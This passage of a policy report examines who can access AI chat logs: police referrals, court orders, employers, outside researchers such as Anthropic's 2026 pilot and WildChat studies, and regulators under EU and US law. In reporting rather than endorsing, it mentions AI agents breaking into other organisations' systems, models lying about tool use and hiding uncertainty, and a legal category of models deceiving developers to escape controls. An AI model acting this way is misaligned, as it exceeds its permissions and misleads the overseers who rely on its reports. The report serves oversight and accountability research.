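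In Brazil, a 36-year-old farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI told the FBI about his chats and the FBI passed the information on. Rijo reports that the farmer is accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His lawyer says he is innocent and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, leaving out the replies is a serious flaw whether or not he is guilty, because a question like "How would he do it?" is alarming on its own but ordinary if the chatbot has just proposed the plot of a thriller.

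The Canadian law professor Michael Geist makes a broader objection in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He argues that making companies report what users write in private encourages them to monitor everyone more closely, and that the same logic would apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He would judge OpenAI on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He wants companies to publish their escalation standards and an annual count of disclosures, and wants the government to set uniform standards if the published ones prove too strict.

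Geist is right that nobody can debate a threshold they haven't seen, but publishing the 2025 rule wouldn't have changed the decision about the Tumbler Ridge account. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, note that the systems had flagged the attacker's conversations several times, and a rule that requires a stated target, means and date will miss people who don't state all three. OpenAI's current, looser wording seems better, provided that a person decides each case and the police receive both sides of the conversation. Somebody outside the company should also check a sample of its decisions, including decisions not to report.

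### Courts, police and employers

A company may keep logs to catch scammers and then have to give them to someone with different interests. In the best-known example, The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, and the Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often the chatbot had reproduced their articles.

In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The publishers suing OpenAI argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence. If so, the deleted chats would be missing not at random. The order covered consumer accounts and much API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had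 to keep what it had already saved.

The court then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI had offered a sample of that size but later proposed to search it and give the publishers only the relevant chats, saying that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample was unrelated to the case. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The court thought that removing identifiers and limiting who could see the material gave users enough protection. The users were not parties to the lawsuit, and some might still be recognisable.

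This history makes any promise about deletion less reliable. A company can sincerely tell users that it erases chats within 30 days, and a court can order it to keep them soon afterwards.

Police in the United States normally need a search warrant to make a company disclose the content of private messages. OpenAI gave governments data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, according to TechSpot. That is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Police often don't need to get chats from the company, because they can read them on a suspect's phone.

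TechSpot also describes a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, since much evidence never becomes public. Chatbot conversations generally lack the legal protection that covers talking to a lawyer, doctor or therapist. In one case, a teenager was suing social media companies over addiction and mental-health problems, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In it, he had asked what his father meant by a remark about the size of the settlement.

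Employers have the easiest access to people's logs. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reports that the business versions of ChatGPT and Claude can let an administrator see employees' chats and files, depending on the service. An employer that bought the accounts for drafting contracts can later use them to look for whoever leaked a memo. The same article cites a DuckDuckGo survey in which 75 per cent of respondents didn't know, or weren't sure, that police could demand their chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and so benefits from such findings, but the result fits what the earlier studies found about users' expectations.

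### What people stop writing

People can change what they write when they learn that somebody may be watching. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by about 20 per cent after the revelations.

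In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2017) compared Google search volumes before and after the same event in June 2013. They had people rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get somebody into trouble. Searches for the riskiest terms fell by a few per cent. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms, which suggests that the effect can extend well beyond searches about terrorism.

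Neither study could randomly assign people to hear about the surveillance, so other news may explain part of the change. In *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) ran an experiment with 255 people. She reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity and asked all of them whether they would comment on or share a Facebook post about US air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to express a view they thought was unpopular, mainly if they also believed the surveillance was justified. The experiment measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do.

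All three studies concern government surveillance, and none involves chatbots. The effect on chatbot use could be smaller, because many users don't realise anybody might read their chats, or larger, because they have more to lose. In the DuckDuckGo survey, one in three AI users had told a chatbot a secret they had kept from people they trust.

If people stopped telling chatbots about violent thoughts, the logs would also become less reliable evidence of how well chatbots respond. Suppose 1,000 people a month tell a chatbot that they sometimes think about hurting someone, and it answers 50 of them badly. If news of police referrals makes a fifth of these people stop, and they are typical of the rest, the log will contain about 40 bad answers a month. The safety team might credit its latest update for the drop, even though the chatbot still answers 5% of these people badly.

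The people who stop probably won't be typical, either. Those with a real plan have the most reason to move to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no reviewer will see their conversations. Others, who have frightening thoughts but no plan, may tell nobody and so never see the crisis line that ChatGPT would have suggested.

### Protecting the person in the log

Companies can limit these harms, though each safeguard has a weakness.

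| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate access for research and enforcement | A chat that someone shared for research gets them banned | A researcher may come across a real threat |
| Short retention | Courts, hackers or a future employer's lawyers reach old chats | Investigators lose evidence too, and a court can stop the deletion |
| A record of every time staff open a chat | Employees look up an ex-partner or a celebrity | It deters nobody unless someone else checks it |
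| Human review before a ban or referral | A classifier mistakes a novel for a plan | A stranger reads the chat, and may make the same mistake |
| Notice with reasons | The user can't tell what they did wrong | It can warn a criminal |
| Appeal to a new reviewer | A wrong decision stands | Many people never appeal |

Research should be kept separate from enforcement, with one exception. If an analyst studying health questions finds a credible threat to kill somebody, she should be able to pass that one conversation to the safety team through a written emergency procedure, but not look up the user herself. Without such a rule, a company would have to either ignore the threat or use every study to look for suspects.

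Retention involves a harder trade-off. A company can go back over old flags, as Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to do, only if it has kept them. Keeping flagged chats longer than ordinary ones is a sensible compromise, provided that chats a reviewer has cleared, such as the crime writer's, return to the normal deletion schedule. Otherwise the company will keep the most records on the people its classifier most often misjudges.

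Records of who accessed the logs matter because a company's own employees can misuse their access. In 2010, after reports that an engineer had read teenagers' messages, Google confirmed that it had fired him for breaking its privacy rules. He had legitimate access to the systems for his job, so restricting access to trained staff wouldn't have stopped him.

Companies could do more to notify people of action taken against them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" notify users with details and reasons. On its page about Britain's Online Safety Act, OpenAI says it aims to complete reviews of appeals within 10 business days, with longer for complex cases. A two-week wait is a serious problem for somebody whose business depends on ChatGPT, though tolerable for somebody who uses it for recipes.

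If a company reports a user to the police but leaves the account open, the user may have no decision to appeal. They may first learn of the report when an officer comes to their door, or never learn of it. Telling them beforehand could endanger a victim, but the company could tell them later. US law already requires judges to notify the targets of most criminal wiretaps, normally within 90 days after the wiretap ends. AI companies could adopt a similar rule for referrals that police close without charge, with an exception where telling the person would put someone at risk.

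## Giving outside researchers and regulators access

Suppose the travel agency announces that its assistant makes false confirmations in only 0.04 per cent of cases. That figure is correct as a share of replies, but the share of customers affected is ten times higher. A consumer group that suspected this couldn't check, because only the agency has the log. Whoever holds a log decides which question to ask, which conversations to include, which AI judge labels them and which results to publish. At each of these steps, a company can mislead people without stating anything false, or make an honest mistake that nobody else can notice.

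Outsiders can rely on what the company publishes, ask it to analyze its logs to answer their questions, or study chats that users have made public or donated. Regulators can also use legal powers to demand information.

### What companies choose to publish

A company can draw on more data for its own reports than any outsider has, but as Anthropic acknowledges, companies often write these reports to answer their own questions rather than researchers'. They may also leave out a number readers need. Anthropic, for example, published how many accounts it had banned but not how many accounts there were in total.

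It is easier to hold OpenAI to its forecasts of failure rates because the team committed to them before looking at the results. But the same team chose the categories, ran the judge and measured the outcome.

Governments can ask companies to share more data. Stein and colleagues suggest that companies regularly report totals, as payment companies do to Britain's Office for National Statistics. They warn that voluntary requests can cause selection bias, because some companies will provide more than others. A company with embarrassing logs has the most reason to withhold them, so an average across the companies that volunteer data would probably make the industry look safer than it is.

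### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use its logs to answer their own questions: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, which evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

The researchers received only cluster summaries and totals from Anthropic Insights, the system formerly called Clio, and did not see any conversations. Imperial College's auditors checked the summaries and totals for privacy before publication. Each study went through six stages.

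1. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. Anthropic's staff helped them phrase the questions in a form the system could run.
2. They tried the questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the actual chats, and then had a last chance to revise them.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version.
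4. Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, with a separate random sample for each group.
5. Anthropic's staff read every cluster summary and removed or redacted some.
6. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first write-up.

The contracts let Anthropic review the research only for accuracy and for material that could compromise users' privacy, help people break its rules, or reveal its confidential information. The researchers are allowed to publish findings that embarrass the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to their descriptions of its method but left the conclusions to them. A less scrupulous company could use a right to review "accuracy" to fight an unwelcome result.

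| Group | Source of conversations | Clusters removed or redacted | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These shares are small, but the content of the clusters matters more than their number. Anthropic passed on most clusters about misuse but withheld those that described how users had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. Publishing the withheld clusters would be reckless because they could show others how to evade the safeguards, but someone studying how well the safeguards work would want to see them. Anthropic could show them to a vetted researcher in confidence.

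The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. The group also found that friction was common but often useful, because it led people to clarify what they wanted.

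Early results from a study at Oxford link users' feelings to Claude's behaviour. Users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. The study can't show which caused which, since a cheerful user may also draw out a warm reply. Claude also judged both sides of each conversation, so some of the link could appear because it tends to read friendly exchanges generously.

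METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. It had Claude guess how long each task would have taken without AI and compared that with how long the task actually took. In preliminary results, newer models saved more time than older ones. Claude's guesses also correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. That correlation supports comparisons between models better than it supports any particular figure for time saved. If Claude guessed twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect, but the estimated speed-up would be double the true one.

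### What the pilot's researchers couldn't check

The results depend on how Claude interpreted each question, and a badly worded question can produce misleading categories. Anthropic's own researchers therefore revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review for every new set of results.

Testing on WildChat caught some errors but not all. Its chats are more casual and creative than Claude's, and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording was at fault. That was the right decision, but the researchers had no way to confirm this themselves. Anthropic has published the exact output each group received, so anyone can check whether the researchers interpreted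 the clusters fairly, but nobody outside the company can check the clusters against the chats.

The samples also included only conversations from Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans, leaving out its Team, Enterprise and API customers. For METR, Anthropic sampled only users who let Anthropic train on their data. METR wants to know how much AI speeds up professional work, including AI research, but much of that work happens on company accounts.

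Anthropic chose the three groups because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot. This is a sensible way to start, but the researchers most likely to ask awkward questions may be those the company distrusts. Any interested researcher can now fill in a form, but Anthropic still decides whom to admit.

The process was also slow. The partnerships began in February, and when Anthropic published its account in August, two of the three groups were still writing up their results. Anthropic describes the work as resource-intensive and hasn't decided whether it can expand the programme. An outside group investigating a sudden rise in dangerous advice would need an answer much sooner.

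Cluster sizes are a poor measure of how common a harm is, so a regulator would need totals in fixed categories. The regulator would still have to trust Claude's labels.

### Testing WildChat as a substitute

Researchers can read public chats in full. The public WildChat dataset contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, all from people who agreed to their release.

People who know that strangers will read their chats may differ from other users, and they are less likely to ask about an affair or a tumour. The conversations are also short. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67 per cent had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent were a single greeting.

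Outsiders normally can't measure how much this matters, but OpenAI could, because it also has the private logs. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three models and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic after each model's release.

Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, and those from recent private conversations by 1.75. If a failure really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of 2.44 would put the estimate at about 24 or 4 per 100,000, and an error of 1.75 at about 18 or 6. Individual estimates can be much worse. In Sheahan and Carroll's version of the analysis, which covers two more models, 95 per cent of estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

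Old chats can reveal faults in newer models. When GPT-5.1 replied to WildChat conversations, it used its browser as a calculator about as often as it did in real use, even though no model was doing this when people wrote the messages.

WildChat was a much poorer guide to failures that arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such categories, including lying about tools and promising to work in the background, as for the others. That is hard to reconcile with the overall average of 2.44, which would be above 12 if six of the 19 categories had errors 37 times as large as the rest. The 37-fold figure comes from raw errors, while the 2.44 is adjusted for categories with few or no cases, which may explain much of the difference. A second measure, which allows for chance in rare events, also showed significantly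 larger errors for these six categories, so the direction of the gap is clear even though its size is uncertain.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning text either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour, such as deception about tools, rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The error grew most for hiding uncertainty from the user, where it roughly tripled; a judge who sees only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

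A public dataset also lets researchers compare different companies' models on the same messages. Sheahan and Carroll did this for 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of those models had also appeared in an Anthropic comparison based on invented scenarios, and their order was almost the same in both. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

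These results show that volunteered chats, even old and unrepresentative ones, can indicate which ordinary failures are common and which are rare, and that they identify the better of two models more often than guessing would. The results don't show how much bias comes from volunteering, because WildChat also differs from current traffic in age, length and the tools available. To measure that bias, OpenAI would have to ask a random sample of today's users for permission to publish their chats, then check how the chats of those who agreed differ from everyone else's.

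Outside researchers also can't repeat the validation, because the rates of 2.44 and 1.75 both depend on private traffic that only OpenAI can measure. WildChat's conversations come from ChatGPT, so Williams and colleagues aren't sure that it works as well for other companies' models, and they encourage those companies to run the same test.

### Donating chats to researchers

In a data donation, people download their own chat history and give it to a research team. The company doesn't choose the questions or review the results. The researchers can read the chats, check every label, and ask the donors what happened next. If Ruth donated her chat about her swollen calf, a researcher could ask whether she had phoned her surgeon and what the doctors found, which the company's logs would not contain.

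Donation can therefore provide the link between use and harm that Stein and colleagues want, with the consent of the person harmed. But only people who know about the study and are willing to take part will donate, and the earlier comparisons of donors with other users show that this can distort the results in either direction. Donors can also delete embarrassing chats before donating. A donated ChatGPT history wouldn't include Dana's conversation with the travel agency's assistant, because that conversation isn't stored in a ChatGPT account.

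Donated chats also expose people other than the donor. Ruth can agree to share details of her illness, but her chat also names Dr Hale. A research team can keep donations on a secure server and delete Ruth's if she changes her mind. But nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded from a public dataset such as WildChat.

Stein and colleagues call for more datasets like WildChat, covering different sectors and uses. A government could fund a panel of people recruited at random and pay them to share new chats each month, including work with agents. Some people would refuse, but researchers would at least know how many they had invited and could follow up with some who refused.

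### What regulators can demand

Most of the new AI laws require companies to report incidents but don't let regulators inspect logs. An incident report covers only what the company has decided went wrong, and the company chooses how to describe it. A regulator with access to the logs could also look for incidents that the company missed or played down.

| Law | Incident reports | Access to logs | Applies from |
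|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Yes, if the provider controls the logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 for log access |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | No explicit right, but the Commission can demand relevant information | 2 August 2026 for the Commission's enforcement powers |
| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | None | January 2026 |
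| New York's RAISE Act | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | None | 1 January 2027 |

The clearest right to logs is in Article 21 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*. A national authority can make a reasoned request for the automatic logs of a high-risk system, and the provider must give access to those under its control. If an employer runs CV-screening software on its own servers, the provider may have no logs to hand over, and the authority would have to rely on the employer's more general duty to cooperate. The right does not apply yet, because the amendments postponed it along with the logging duties.

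The European Commission has different powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (Springlex, 2024) lets it ask a developer for its technical documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance. That could plausibly include failure rates from logs or samples of transcripts, but the article doesn't mention either.

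The Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) took effect in August. Inspectors may get a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and whatever level of access the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer stop logging what they do, so it can't learn what they are testing.

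These powers over a model are strong, but they don't explicitly cover what users have already said to it. Inspectors could run a thousand medical questions through Claude and still not know how many people had received dangerous advice. Employees can often search conversation logs, so the Commission might argue that employee-level access includes them. That reading is untested, and data-protection law would limit such access.

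The Commission can also appoint outside experts. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. A group that had taken part in a pilot like Anthropic's would therefore have to explain that relationship, although it might understand the data best.

The Commission has started using its power to ask for information. In October 2026, its AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

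Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, and fines could reach 3 per cent of yearly sales. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because the break-ins happened during testing and the Act exempts research. If they are right, developers could withhold from the Commission the logs of some of their most serious known failures.

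### Incident reports in California and New York

The American laws give regulators much less access. In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from public-records requests, although the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

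New York's rules are similar but require faster reporting. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. Developers don't have to attach a transcript. The state's new AI office must review the reports and, from 2028, send anonymised totals to the governor and legislative leaders once a year. The reports are exempt from public-records requests.

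Few failures will qualify. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449* defines a critical safety incident as one of the following:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

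The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people, would not have met this definition. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the eleven months of unfiltered contractor chats probably wouldn't have either. A developer whose system gave thousands of users dangerous medical advice could owe New York no report.

A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the Act gives the state no power to search logs for incidents the company didn't report, so the state would have to learn of them from a whistleblower, a victim or the news. Members of the public can report incidents too, though they may not know an AI system was involved.

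Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets New York's AI oversight office consider further reporting rules, including for information after an incident. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second law with independent audits by state-licensed auditors. However, the office got its first full-time employee only in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Even the right to inspect every log would achieve little without analysts who know what to ask for.

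The three laws also give independent researchers no right to access chat logs. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers demand certain data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but the AI Act has no equivalent.

### Checking a company's claim

If a company announces that its new model gives dangerous medical advice half as often as the old one, how far outsiders can test that claim depends on the kind of access they have.

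| Route | Independence | Privacy | Representativeness | Could an outsider verify the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Low | Outsiders see no chats | Potentially the best, but the company picks the sample | No, beyond checking that the figures are consistent |
| Queries run by the company | Moderate | Outsiders see only totals and summaries | Good for consumer accounts, with business use missing in Anthropic's pilot | Partly, if they trust the AI judge |
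| Public or donated chats | High | Researchers or the public read whole chats | Often poor, especially for agents and sensitive subjects | They could check the labels but not the real rate |
| Compulsory access | High, if the regulator has enough expertise | Officials may read chats without users' consent | Potentially the best, for logs that still exist | Yes, but only if the law covers the transcripts |

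To check this claim, an outsider could start by replaying public chats through both models. If the new model did no better, that would be a good reason to question the company, but it wouldn't prove the company wrong. A regulator could then ask for the judge's instructions, the sample sizes and the number of conversations excluded. No one would need to read private chats unless those answers left serious doubt.

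Even then, an auditor wouldn't need the whole log. If the company says that 90 per cent of its judge's flags are correct, she can pick 400 flagged conversations at random and read them on the company's premises with the names removed. If 360 are correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 87 to 93 per cent. She would read the private medical questions of at most 400 people, while a regulator that copied the log would hold hundreds of thousands of chats. To look for failures the judge missed, she would also need to read unflagged conversations.

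The auditor has to draw the sample herself and compare the size of the log with an independent count, such as one from billing records. Otherwise, the company could remove the worst conversations before she arrives. She also needs a lawful basis for reading health data, which the AI Act's general powers may not provide.

Outside scrutiny can help before an auditor reads anything, as it did when Anthropic came across the fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for METR.
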